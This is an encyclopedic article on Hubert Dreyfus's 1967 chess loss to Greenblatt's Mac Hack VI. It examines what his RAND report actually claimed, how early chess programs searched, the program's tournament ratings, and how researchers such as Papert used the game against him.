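# Hubert Dreyfus's 1967 chess loss to Mac Hack and its use in arguments about AI skepticism

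## What did Dreyfus say about chess computers before he played one?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and, from the mid-1960s, the best-known critic of artificial intelligence (AI). In 1967, while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he lost a chess game there to Mac Hack VI, a program Richard Greenblatt had written for the PDP-6 computer. AI researchers presented the loss as a rebuttal of his criticism, and Dreyfus answered that they had misquoted him. Writers have since retold the story, some as a warning to people who declare what computers will never do, others as an example of a skeptic treated unfairly. Which interpretation is more accurate depends largely on what Dreyfus had published before the game.

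Dreyfus came to the subject through the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. Martin and Williams (2025) recount in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* that he had just filed his doctoral dissertation at Harvard when he spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, studying the philosophical questions raised by "thinking machines". In December 1965 RAND published his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965; "the RAND report"), with a notice that the views were his own. The title was an insult, comparing AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and, encouraged by that success, spent centuries trying to make gold.

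Dreyfus criticized symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the time, in which programmers tried to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to symbols. He found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty, while pattern recognition, the other area he surveyed, had been hard from the start. He was harshest about chess, and thought its history could serve as a model for studying how the field produced "intellectual smog".

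### Simon's prediction and the ten-year-old

In Dreyfus's account, the smog began with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon gave the talk, but Simon and Newell (1958) explained in the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, that the ideas were joint work with his colleague Allen Newell. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* entry quotes Hans Berliner, a chess master who later wrote chess programs, as saying that he laughed because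 he "knew too much about chess".

Dreyfus compared the prediction with the record of chess programs so far. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had produced a program that played legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. The Bernstein program for the IBM 704 followed in 1957 and used a full board. In 1958 Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program, NSS, which they called good in the opening though "not yet fully debugged". It played poorly in its few recorded games, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

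Later writers turned the last sentence of that story into a prediction about all computers, but in the RAND report it describes one game on one date. The game was weak evidence of what machines could do, since it was five years old by then and the program had known bugs. Dreyfus used it mainly to challenge the program's reputation. In 1959, for instance, the philosopher Michael Scriven had asserted that machines were "already capable of a good game".

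### How a program picks a move

Dreyfus's explanation for these failures depends on how chess programs work. The basic method comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, whose *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) works through a case in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions with a formula that mostly counts material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn). It then assumes that Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White. This leaves White at +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so the program plays the first. A program that examines every legal continuation to a chosen depth performs exhaustive search. Dreyfus called such calculation "counting out".

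A typical chess position offers about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives around a thousand continuations, and Shannon put the number for a forty-move game at 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked a million of these per second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Programs therefore stop early and score whatever position they have reached. Even three moves by each side give 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, lines of play. In checkers, the same depth gives fewer than 118,000, assuming an average of seven legal moves, the value that Papert (1968) takes as plausible in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

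An obvious way to shorten the search is to skip most of the moves. Chess players have rules of thumb, such as putting rooks on open files (columns clear of pawns). Programmers call a rule like this, which usually helps but can fail, a heuristic. In selective search, a program uses heuristics to keep only the most promising moves in each position. If it keeps five, three moves by each side produce 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, lines, and the program can use the time saved to look further ahead. A program that discards any move giving up a queen for a pawn saves a lot of time, but it will miss the rare queen sacrifice that forces checkmate.

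As a fix, Newell had suggested having the machine examine queen sacrifices at random now and then. Dreyfus replied, reasonably, that a player needs to look at a queen sacrifice when the position calls for one. Heuristics were supposed to identify those positions, but he wrote that nobody had found any that did, because all existing ones either excluded some possibly good moves or let the search tree grow explosively.

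### Zeroing in

Dreyfus thought he knew why people manage this and programs did not. His evidence was a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud, which Simon had used to show that people search by heuristics. The player first says that he notices an undefended rook, and only then works out which moves might win it. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, and this player still had many to consider after he spotted the rook, so he could hardly have found it by going through the board's possibilities one by one. Dreyfus argued that the player "zeroed in". Cues from all over the board, which the player never attends to individually, make some part of it look promising or dangerous. Dreyfus called this marginal awareness "the fringes of consciousness", a phrase he borrowed from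 the psychologist William James.

Simon's side could reply that the player had run through the alternatives unconsciously. Dreyfus answered with a dilemma. If the unconscious calculation is fast and accurate, it should produce the best move, and the player should not have to stop at the rook and work through the rest consciously. If it is inadequate, he should gain nothing by switching to a conscious version of the same process. The argument is ingenious, but it overlooks that a quick, rough scan followed by a slow check is a sensible way to divide the work, even if both stages are calculation. Selective search works this way.

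Dreyfus also argued against heuristics themselves, and this argument is the closest he came to claiming that chess programs must fail in principle. His example was the word "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks it, but also on what defends it, whether the capture would uncover a check, who is ahead and who has the initiative. Dreyfus argued on pages 72 to 74 that a sufficiently refined definition would include things like a forced mate, which the programmer cannot define without asking again which pieces are in danger, so the definition becomes circular. A program must then either use a crude definition and play crudely, or try for a complete one and get stuck in a loop. A human player avoids this problem by making "danger" only as precise as the decision requires.

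Shannon had already described a way around much of this problem. He proposed applying the scoring formula only to quiet positions and handling exchanges by following the actual captures until they ran out. A program that can play out the captures and count the remaining pieces has less need of a definition of danger. Dreyfus admitted that it was "not clear" how complete the definition would have to be for good play, or even mediocre play. He had shown that a heuristic definition would have gaps, but it would take better programs to find out how much those gaps would weaken a program's play in an actual game.

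### A report, a classification and a forecast

Dreyfus made different kinds of claims about chess machines, which need to be judged on different evidence. On page 10 he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the world championship was only two years away, a dig at Simon. He said the latest attempt, by Burton Bloom at MIT, played "a stupid game". These statements are about 1965, so a better program in 1967 could make them obsolete without making them false. The claim about amateur chess was arguably a little harsh even for 1965, because on page 6 Dreyfus had quoted, without disputing it, a description of two games by the Bernstein program as "passable amateur games".

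From page 75, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas: rote association, such as memorising nonsense syllables; non-formal activity, such as using ordinary language; "simple-formal" activity, where he put nim, tic-tac-toe and checkers; and "complex-formal" activity, where he put chess and go. His table on page 76 lists chess and go as "uncomputable games". On page 79 he explained that complex-formal systems include those that "in practice, cannot be dealt with by exhaustive enumeration". He did not mean "uncomputable" in the mathematical sense, that no procedure exists even in principle, which is untrue of chess. He allowed that the line between simple and complex "need not be absolute", but held that the difference in degree became a difference in kind once programmers tried to cross it.

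Dreyfus made his forecast in the summary, on page iii. He wrote that significant developments in two of the four areas, the non-formal and the complex-formal, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. Near the end, on page 84, he wrote that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. The forecast covers chess, but he gave no date and never defined "significant", so it is hard to say which program would have refuted it.

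However, Dreyfus wrote on page 70 that a "problem can in principle always be solved on a digital computer", provided that the data and the rules are explicit, as they are in chess. Two pages earlier he had called the limits of search in games like chess "only a practical objection", since in principle a machine could calculate the whole maze. The paragraph just before that concession ends with the words "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", which can be mistaken for a prophecy when quoted alone.

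Martin and Williams conclude that Dreyfus did not hold that computers would never play good chess, and the text seems to support them. The forecast on page iii was still wrong, because IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a digital computer.

### Does the argument support the forecast?

Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's path from "programs play badly" to "uncomputable" as a process of elimination. If a computer can master chess in practice, either it can trace the whole tree of moves or there is a shortcut that makes tracing unnecessary. It cannot trace the tree, and there is no shortcut, so chess is not computable in practice.

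In nim, a machine can use a shortcut to play perfectly without looking ahead. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The machine writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position. Nobody knows a comparable formula for chess, though Martin and Williams point out that Dreyfus gave no general argument that one could not exist.

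They add selective search as a further alternative, which Dreyfus did argue against on the ground that expert players cannot put what they know into rules. They also think he overlooked that a machine could draw on records of experts' games. Deep Blue stored 700,000 past games. When a position had occurred before, it gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen and won with, and sometimes it played such a move with no search at all. It could therefore use the experts' skill without anyone having to state it as rules.

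The list omits a more obvious option, which Shannon had described in 1950: a program can search exhaustively to a limited depth, score the positions crudely, and play fairly well without solving the game. The omission matters because "computable" changes meaning during the argument. Being unable to trace the whole tree of moves prevents a machine from playing perfectly by that method, but not from beating an amateur or a master, neither of whom plays perfectly. Dreyfus himself reported that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which searched without heuristics of the kind he was criticising, had beaten a former Connecticut champion. In a footnote on page 79, he added that wherever anyone had compared the two, programs without heuristics had done as well as programs with them, or better.

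Dreyfus's only evidence that this would not work in chess was the track record, which in 1965 meant about nine years and a few programs on slow machines. Papert later complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand times the capacity might do. Dreyfus was more careful in the body of the report than in its summary. On page 64 he wrote that only experimentation could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would push the frontier, and that the boundary "may be near". On page 65 he conceded that there was no way to set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results. Given these qualifications, his forecast amounts to a guess from a short run of disappointments. Even if his account of how people see a chessboard were entirely correct, it would not limit how well a machine could play by other means.

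### The New Yorker's version

Most people who heard of the argument learned of it from sources other than RAND. On 11 June 1966 The New Yorker ran an item by Jacob R. Brackman that listed Simon's four predictions, chess first, and then introduced Dreyfus's paper as one "which says computers can't, and won't". Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game* reprints a long excerpt of the item.

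Martin and Williams point out that "can't and won't" has two readings. If it means that no computer will become chess champion within Simon's ten years, it was correct and matches what Dreyfus had written. If it means that no computer ever will, it was wrong and leaves out his concession that chess is solvable in principle. Nothing in the sentence settles which reading is right, although the deadline in the previous sentence favours the narrower one.

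Brackman also retold the story of the ten-year-old in The New Yorker, but he left out the date of the defeat, which Dreyfus had given as October 1960. He called it the "latest recorded bout" of a "highly publicized program", so a reader in the summer of 1966 could easily have taken it for recent news.

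## What happened in the 1967 game, and how strong were the players?

The program that would beat Dreyfus did not yet exist when Brackman's item appeared in June 1966. *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967) dates the start of work to mid-November 1966. Greenblatt had dropped out of MIT and then returned to work in its AI laboratory. On a trip to Stanford, he read printouts from an older chess program, written by the MIT student Alan Kotok with his adviser John McCarthy. "I was just horrified by the play," he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005). Within a few weeks he had his own program running on the laboratory's PDP-6, and people there began to play against it.

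Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician and one of Dreyfus's fiercest critics, wrote in January 1968 that he had arranged for Dreyfus to play. Greenblatt remembered that Gerald Sussman, a member of the group, brought Dreyfus over and suggested a friendly game. Both accounts could be true, but Papert is the better witness because he was describing something he had done himself, at most about a year earlier. Greenblatt was not in the room, according to a 1992 interview quoted by a user on the Chessgames entry for *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, an article based partly on 2020 interviews with Greenblatt, places the game in the AI laboratory.

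The date of the game is uncertain. Greenblatt's account suggests it came before the program's first tournament, which began on 21 January 1967, but his memory of that tournament is shaky. He recalled the program drawing with a man named Ben Landey. According to the Chess Life report, reprinted in Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017), the program drew with a player named Conroy, and Landey was the tournament director. Papert said the game took place while an article by Dreyfus, published in September 1967, was still in press. A game file that Wolfram uses to demonstrate its chess software is dated 22 September 1967, without a source, which would be very late for an article due out that month to still be in press. The evidence can't date the game much more closely than the first nine months of 1967. The uncertainty matters a little because Greenblatt kept improving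 the program, and its January version was a good deal weaker than its later ones.

### The game

Dreyfus played White and lost in 37 moves. The opening was a Giuoco Piano, one of the first that beginners learn. In it, both players advance the king's pawn two squares, then bring out a knight, then a bishop that points at the opponent's king's side.

The chess writer Bill Wall gives the fullest account of what followed in *MacHack Attack* (2008), but he cites no source for it. By his account, Dreyfus was already losing when he found a move that threatened to win the program's queen. The program's only defense was to keep checking Dreyfus's king until it could fork his king and queen (attack both at once) and force an exchange of queens, which it did. Dreyfus's position then worsened, and the program checkmated him in the middle of the board, far from where a king normally shelters.

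Papert wrote in a memo that he saw Dreyfus "very roundly trounced" and that the machine had won "effortlessly". Herbert Simon, who according to Wall watched the game, described "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" (weak players), with "great moments of drama and disaster". The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* entry includes the same quotation but credits Wall, so it adds no independent support.

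If Wall describes the game correctly, "trounced" is fair, since Dreyfus stood worse before the queen episode and lost badly after it. "Effortlessly" is harder to defend, because the program needed a sequence of checks to avoid losing its queen. Simon had no reason to flatter Dreyfus, who had mocked his predictions in print, and Simon's account makes both players look fallible.

### How Mac Hack chose a move

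Mac Hack used selective search, the method whose prospects Dreyfus had doubted. Its plausible-move generator first ranked every legal move by how promising it looked. To do this, it kept tables of which pieces attacked which squares, which pieces were pinned (unable to move without exposing something more valuable), and who would come out ahead if both sides traded everything they could on a given square. After each move it updated only the entries that had changed. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* counts fifty heuristics based on Greenblatt's own knowledge of chess.

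The program then looked ahead along only the best-ranked moves. Greenblatt, with a listing in front of him, recalled that in tournaments it considered the top 15 moves for itself, the top 15 replies to each, then 9, 9 and 7 at the next three levels, plus any captures not already on the list. Without those captures, that gives 15 × 15 × 9 × 9 × 7, or 127,575, lines of play. He put the average number of legal moves at about 36, so searching every move to the same depth would have covered 36<sup>5</sup>, or roughly 60 million, lines.

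Even 127,575 positions were far too many to examine, since Wall puts the program's speed at about ten positions a second and tournament rules allowed about three minutes a move. To fit within that limit, the program used alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot change the decision. In Shannon's example of three moves with three replies each, suppose the program has already found that White's first move is worth +1. It then finds that the first reply it checks to the second move leaves White at −7. Black can therefore make the second move worse for White than the first, so the program can reject it without scoring the other two replies. If the same thing happens with the third move, the program scores five positions instead of nine and still picks the same move.

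Luck here means trying the best moves first, so the plausible-move generator helped by putting the moves in a useful order as well as by shortening the list. With perfect ordering, the five-level search needs only 1,079 lines. Of these, 945 (15 × 9 × 7) test the program's alternatives against the opponent's best replies, and 135 (15 × 9) test the opponent's alternatives against the program's best moves, with one line belonging to both groups. The table shows how each saving affected search time at ten positions a second, ignoring the extra time spent on captures.

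| Moves considered at each of five levels | All lines | Time | Lines with ideal alpha-beta | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 60,466,176 | 70 days | 47,951 | 80 minutes |
| 15, 15, 9, 9, 7 | 127,575 | 3.5 hours | 1,079 | under 2 minutes |

No real program orders its moves perfectly, so the actual times would have been longer. Even with alpha-beta, this machine could not search every move to five levels under tournament conditions, so Dreyfus's practical objection to "counting out" was sound for the hardware of 1967.

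Greenblatt thought the widths separated his program from Kotok's, which had looked at four moves near the top of the tree and only one at the deepest levels. Because the ranking of moves was only a rough guess, checking several gave a program some chance of correcting a mistake. If it followed only its first choice, the mistake carried into everything above it in the tree. Greenblatt later told Kotok that his program would have played better searching seven moves at each of two levels than searching eight narrow levels. He attributed the error to Kotok and McCarthy being weak players with a romantic view of chess, in which losing a pawn here or there did not much matter. Papert adds that the widths in Greenblatt's program were adjustable, so it could examine every legal move at the first few levels and avoid the simple traps that catch novices.

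Mac Hack played out any captures before scoring the position at the end of a line of moves, as Shannon had proposed. Otherwise, if a line stopped just after its queen had taken the opponent's queen, the program would score the position as a queen ahead, even though a pawn was about to recapture. It also searched further when two of a player's pieces were under attack at once, since one move might not save both.

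Mac Hack also saved work by keeping a table of positions it had already evaluated and looking them up when they recurred, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it was the first chess program to do this. It also had an opening book of perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 moves, which it typically followed for six or seven moves. Larry Kaufman, an MIT student and strong tournament player, compiled the book to steer the program towards the open, tactical positions it handled best. One or both of these features may have been missing when Dreyfus played. Greenblatt said that Kaufman arrived only after that game. The table had room for 32,000 positions, but CASTAC reports that the computer had just 16,000 words of memory at the first two tournaments.

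### The queen sacrifice

Dreyfus had argued that no known heuristic could tell a program when a queen sacrifice was worth examining. In *Mac Hack VI competes* (2010), Lawrence Krakauer, who followed the tournament games from the laboratory, describes a game in which a master watching with the team spotted a forced checkmate that began with a queen sacrifice. The others ran to the line printer to see how the program had ranked the move, and found it last on the list. A program that searched only its top-ranked moves would never have examined it.

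Mac Hack played the sacrifice anyway, after an unusually long pause, and its score showed that it had found the forced mate. Greenblatt was puzzled until he remembered that he had told the program to examine every check, however foolish it looked, and the sacrifice was a check. Krakauer, writing more than forty years later, warns that his memory may be unreliable, but the explanation fits how the program worked.

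This partly answers Dreyfus. "Examine every check" is a crude rule that requires no understanding of the position, and it takes little computation because most positions offer few checks. It finds sacrifices only when they give check. The rule would also have helped in the game against Dreyfus, where only a series of checks could save the program's queen, but nobody has recorded whether Greenblatt had added it by then.

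### The tournament record

On 21 January 1967, members of the laboratory took a teletype by taxi to the Boylston Chess Club in Boston and connected it by telephone to the PDP-6 across the river. The program entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship under the name "Robert Q". It lost four games and drew one. Landey's report in Chess Life credited it with "a couple of pretty combinations", but called it very weak in the endgame and, for the time being, "a beginner". The magazine gave it a provisional rating of 1239.

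The program was erratic. Krakauer remembers an early opponent who sacrificed two pieces and a pawn. The program captured all three with its king, which ended up exposed in the middle of the board. The team later concluded that it had played correctly up to that point and only needed to retreat its king. But the program had no rule about keeping its king safe. It rated its position highly and kept developing its other pieces, and the opponent checkmated it. Greenblatt began writing a king-safety rule the same day.

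Greenblatt recalled that Mac Hack won one game and lost four in its second tournament. It lost none in the next, where Greenblatt counted three wins and a draw, and Wall counted two wins and two draws. *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Kuck, 1968) reports that it won a trophy for Class D players and calls it the first program to play "a creditable amateur tournament game". Wall gives its 1967 record as three wins, twelve losses and three draws in four tournaments. One of the wins, over Landey, took only 21 moves. Bobby Fischer, the future world champion, called Landey's play "a disgrace to the human race" when he published the game in a 1968 magazine column, which *Chess and Computers* reproduces.

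Sources give very different ratings for the program, mostly because they describe different dates. Chess for All Ages reports that its rating on the official United States Chess Federation lists rose from 1239 in February 1967 to 1338 in June and 1493 later in the year, all provisional. On the federation's scale, 1200 to 1399 is Class D, which Krakauer describes as a strong social player, and 1400 to 1599 is Class C, an average tournament player. A catalogue entry, the Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005), gives a rating of 1400 and compares it to a good high-school player. That rating is between the June and later figures and may be a round number for the year.

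The highest figure, about 1820, was Greenblatt's figure for the program's best performance rating, the rating that would match its results in one tournament. A few unusually good results can easily distort a rating based on four or five games, so 1820 reflects the program at its best. But an official rating lags behind a player who is improving fast, and by late 1967 the program may have been somewhat stronger than 1493. If Dreyfus played it early in the year, the best estimate of its strength is near 1240. By the summer it would have been nearer 1400 or 1500.

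In the early tournaments, the programmers also helped the program by deciding whether to accept or offer a draw, and they could change the search settings to speed up play if the clock was running down. The federation eventually objected, and Greenblatt wrote code to make those decisions. The programmers' help probably affected the results only slightly, since the program still chose every move.

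### How good was Dreyfus?

Dreyfus does not seem to have had a chess rating. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he called himself a "rank amateur". A chess coach thought even this too generous and judged him "simply a beginner" in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, published a few days after Dreyfus's death. Greenblatt said that Dreyfus was not a strong player and greatly overestimated his own ability.

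Dreyfus had a motive to play down his ability after losing, but Greenblatt also called him weak, even though a stronger opponent would have made the victory more impressive. The coach's opinion deserves the most weight because it is based on the moves. Mac Hack also beat another visitor, the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a letter he sent to Newell and Simon in April 1967, after his loss. Marsland judges in *Computer Chess and Search* that the program was better than most casual players.

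We can infer much less from the result alone. Under the rating system, a player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) points per game. Ignoring draws, this is the player's chance of winning. A player 200 points stronger wins about 76% of games, and one 200 points weaker wins about 24%. If someone had thought Mac Hack equally likely to be 200 points stronger or 200 points weaker than Dreyfus, its win would favour the first possibility by about 3 to 1. The win favours a 200-point advantage over equal strength by only about 1.5 to 1. Three wins in a row would have raised the first ratio to about 32 to 1, but there is a record of only one game between them.

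Combining the coach's judgement with the program's tournament record gives a better estimate. If "beginner" meant a rating of around 1000, the bottom of Class E, the January version of Mac Hack should have beaten Dreyfus about 80% of the time, and the version rated 1493 about 94%.

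## How was the loss used against Dreyfus, and what did he answer?

AI researchers had reasons to enjoy Dreyfus's defeat that had little to do with chess. On 7 November 1966, shortly before Greenblatt began his program, RAND held a symposium where computer scientists discussed Dreyfus's RAND report. According to the transcript, which Dreyfus later quoted in *What Computers Can't Do*, speakers called the report "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, tried to defend its conclusion that researchers should work on cooperation between people and machines. Papert, who arranged the chess game the following year, protested "vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good".

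### The phrase in the SIGART newsletter

The newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI, printed the game. According to Papert, the editors' only comment was a phrase from page 10 of the RAND report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus replied indignantly that they had misquoted him. He said he had stated a fact and had made no prediction.

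Papert described the whole exchange in January 1968, so both items must have appeared between the game and that month. Martin and Williams's bibliography dates the reply, "Statement from Prof. Dreyfus", to 1966. This is almost certainly an error, because they date the game to 1967 and Greenblatt only started work on the program in mid-November 1966.

"Misquoted" is a little strong, since the words were Dreyfus's own. But the editors had cut the opening "Still" and the closing joke that the world championship was only two years away, which tied the words to a particular time. Without them, "no program can" could mean either that no existing program does or that no program possibly could. Papert noticed the double meaning and thought it "savorously unclear who misread whom". A reader who saw the phrase next to a game that a program had just won would probably have taken it as a claim Dreyfus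 still held.

A game played in 1967 could not refute a statement about the programs of 1965. Kuck's May 1968 review of Greenblatt's paper supports Dreyfus's statement about those programs. Kuck wrote that earlier programs had played a scaled-down game, parts of the game, or "a weak overall game". A single win can refute the claim that no program could ever beat an amateur, but only if the loser is a somewhat competent amateur. If the chess coach was right that Dreyfus was simply a beginner, the program's tournament results are better evidence than its win over him.

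The editors could more fairly have criticized the forecast on page iii that significant developments in areas including chess must await a different kind of computer. Mac Hack was evidence against that forecast, although one win over a weak player could not disprove it.

### "Nor Can Dreyfus"

Papert's memo of January 1968, a draft marked "not for distribution", has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", whose first subsection is headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Papert introduced the subsection as a digression to get "a debating point off my chest", and said readers would understand why he found it irresistible. He made a stronger claim in the preface, writing that the game had "shattered" the impression Dreyfus gave that computers were weak.

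He had a better complaint about Dreyfus's use of old evidence. A revised version of the RAND report's argument appeared in 1967 as a chapter in the collection *Phenomenology in America*, and it told the story of the ten-year-old's victory again. By then the story was seven years old and Dreyfus had lost to a much better program. He may have had no chance to change the text, since Papert wrote that the game took place while this chapter was in press. (Papert meant the chapter, and not Dreyfus's article of September 1967, so the article's date does not rule out a game in late September or afterwards.)

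Papert also questioned the defence that page 10 was only a statement of fact. He asked whether Dreyfus would have made the statement if he had known that a strong chess program was about to appear. The question is fair, because Dreyfus had used the poor record of chess programs as evidence that "the boundary is near". A better program therefore weakened his case, even though the sentence about 1965 remained true.

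Papert then asked whether Dreyfus would use the same excuse for his claim that intelligent behavior "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer". If a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow, would he say that the claim had been true when he made it? Papert overreached here, because the claim is about what digital computers can do at any time, so an intelligent one would refute it whenever it appeared. Dreyfus could defend the sentence on page 10 as true when he wrote it without defending everything else he had written in the same way.

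### Was Mac Hack a significant development?

Papert's more serious argument is a dilemma. Dreyfus had never defined the "significant developments" in his forecast, so Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as one.

Dreyfus could say no, because the program only played decent tournament chess. It had not won the world championship and did not think like a human. Papert argued that this answer would leave Dreyfus no grounds for accusing the field of self-delusion, because AI researchers were not aiming only at superhuman machines. They could reasonably hope for a competent translation program without expecting it to be better than Baudelaire.

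This leaves out many chess players. At its late-1967 rating of 1493, Mac Hack was about level with an average tournament player and would have had almost no chance against a master. Dreyfus could have reserved "significant" for master-level play without demanding anything superhuman. Simon had also promised a computer world champion by 1967, and it was fair to call that promise too optimistic. But Dreyfus had accused researchers in general of excessive optimism, and Papert was right that the charge did not fit those who would have been pleased with a program that played like a decent club player. It is also odd to call a boundary "near" if most chess players cannot reach it.

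Dreyfus could admit that he had been wrong about chess but maintain that his general theory was sound. Papert replied that if Dreyfus's method had misled him about chess, it might mislead him elsewhere, and nobody could tell where to trust it.

This side of the dilemma is the stronger objection to Dreyfus. He had inferred from a series of bad chess programs that the difficulty lay in chess itself. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had never considered a more mundane explanation, the "diligence or competence" of the programmers. Mac Hack supports Papert's point, since Greenblatt followed the same general plan as Kotok and got much better results. Dreyfus's mistake shows that a few failed programs are poor evidence of a permanent limit, whether in chess, language or pattern recognition. But it does not discredit everything he wrote about the last two, where he had other arguments.

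In a footnote, Papert compared Mac Hack's plausible-move generator to what Dreyfus called "zeroing in", but warned readers not to take the analogy too literally. Both pick out moves worth examining before any detailed calculation. Mac Hack's generator was so crude that it ranked a winning queen sacrifice last, but it still worked well enough for club chess, which is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's forecast.

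Papert complained elsewhere in the memo that Dreyfus always asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess, when some computers could play to some degree. Papert's own dilemma has the same fault, because Dreyfus has to choose between "significant" and "not significant". A chess rating would have let them argue about how far programs had come and how far they were likely to get.

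### Dreyfus's account in 1972

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus in effect took the first option. He admitted that Mac Hack had beaten him and called it "reasonably competent", but he considered its success limited. He also claimed some of the credit, writing that his exposé had embarrassed AI workers into finally producing such a program. The timing makes this possible, since Greenblatt started about eleven months after the RAND report. But Greenblatt said he was motivated by his horror at Kotok's program, and there is no evidence that Dreyfus played any part.

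Dreyfus then said that the program's success had revived the field's inflated claims. His first example was Papert's remark that Simon's prediction was "a reasonable statement" of what researchers considered a possible goal for the near future. But his own endnote dates the remark to the symposium of 7 November 1966, before the program existed. Dreyfus made this mistake even though his main complaint was that others had ignored the date of what he wrote.

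His second, more telling example came from Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, who wrote in *Science Journal* in October 1968 that "today machines can play chess at championship level". Nothing in the record supports that. Greenblatt's program had played at a computing congress in Edinburgh that August, and Malik reported in *The brain game* that it won 27 games, lost 25 and drew 8. Counting draws as half a point, it scored 31 out of 60, which by the rating formula made it about 12 points stronger than its average opponent. A player 400 points stronger should have scored about 55. Malik does not identify the opponents, but unless they were of championship strength, Michie was wrong by a wide margin. Malik criticized the "overlarge claims" of 1957, but he was no skeptic and thought the program intelligent.

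Dreyfus returned to the misquotation in an endnote. He complained of the "glee" with which people had announced his defeat to the computer community, as if it vindicated their earlier claims. Alvin Toffler had repeated the story in his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, and Dreyfus objected that Toffler had portrayed him as saying no computer would ever play even amateur chess. Dreyfus reprinted the full passage from page 10 and called it "simply a correct report of the state of the art".

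This is right as a correction of Toffler, who had turned a statement about existing programs into one about all future programs. Martin and Williams trace similar versions to Papert's memo and to a 1969 text by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. Including Papert seems a little harsh. His heading gives the impression that Dreyfus made the broader claim, but in his argument Papert attributed to him only the forecast of no "significant developments", which Dreyfus had made. Dreyfus's endnote omits this forecast, so someone who read only the endnote would think he had made no prediction about chess.

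People still attribute the broader claim to Dreyfus. When the RAND report recently spread on social media, CMK News' *Why is a 60-year-old AI argument going viral?* summarized it as arguing that no computer, however powerful, could ever replicate human intelligence. Dreyfus had explicitly denied this in his 1967 chapter, writing that his argument was about digital computers.

### Saturation

Besides defending what he had said in 1965, Dreyfus wrote that Mac Hack had improved gradually but seemed to have "reached a point of saturation", having lost every tournament game it played in the previous two years. He also quoted the psychologist and chess master Eliot Hearst, who had written in June 1967 that Mac Hack's results gave no reason to revise an earlier, pessimistic assessment by another master, Adriaan de Groot. Dreyfus observed that, with the ten years in Simon's prediction over, the computer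 was "at best a class C amateur".

The rating was accurate, but Dreyfus added that saturation was "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers. That addition turned a report about one program into a claim about all programs, and this time he could not say he had been misquoted.

The evidence was thin even for Mac Hack. In a summary quoted by ChessBase, Greenblatt recalled that the program had played in only about half a dozen human tournaments, and that its best results were a draw with a player rated 1880 and a win over one rated 1720. A few tournaments aren't enough to tell whether a program has reached its limit or had a bad run. Mac Hack was also still playing. The SIGART Newsletter (1973) printed a reader's analysis of a recent game in which its three human opponents had thought they were lost. The reader suggested that they had missed a winning queen sacrifice.

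Meanwhile, other programs had overtaken Mac Hack. A team at Northwestern University won the first United States computer chess championship in 1970 with CHESS 3.0. In 1975 its successor, CHESS 4.4, beat all four opponents to win the team's fifth title in six years. Newborn, in *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship*, wrote that it was playing "stronger chess than ever before", on a very fast computer. Although titles won against other programs don't show how a machine would do against people, they show that work on computer chess had not stalled with Mac Hack.

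The new programs improved through a method that Dreyfus had neglected. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, writes that programmers almost completely abandoned selective search after CHESS 4.0 won the championship in the early 1970s. They returned to Shannon's simpler method, exhaustive search to a limited depth, and combined it with alpha-beta pruning. This method needed little knowledge of chess, and it improved as computers got faster.

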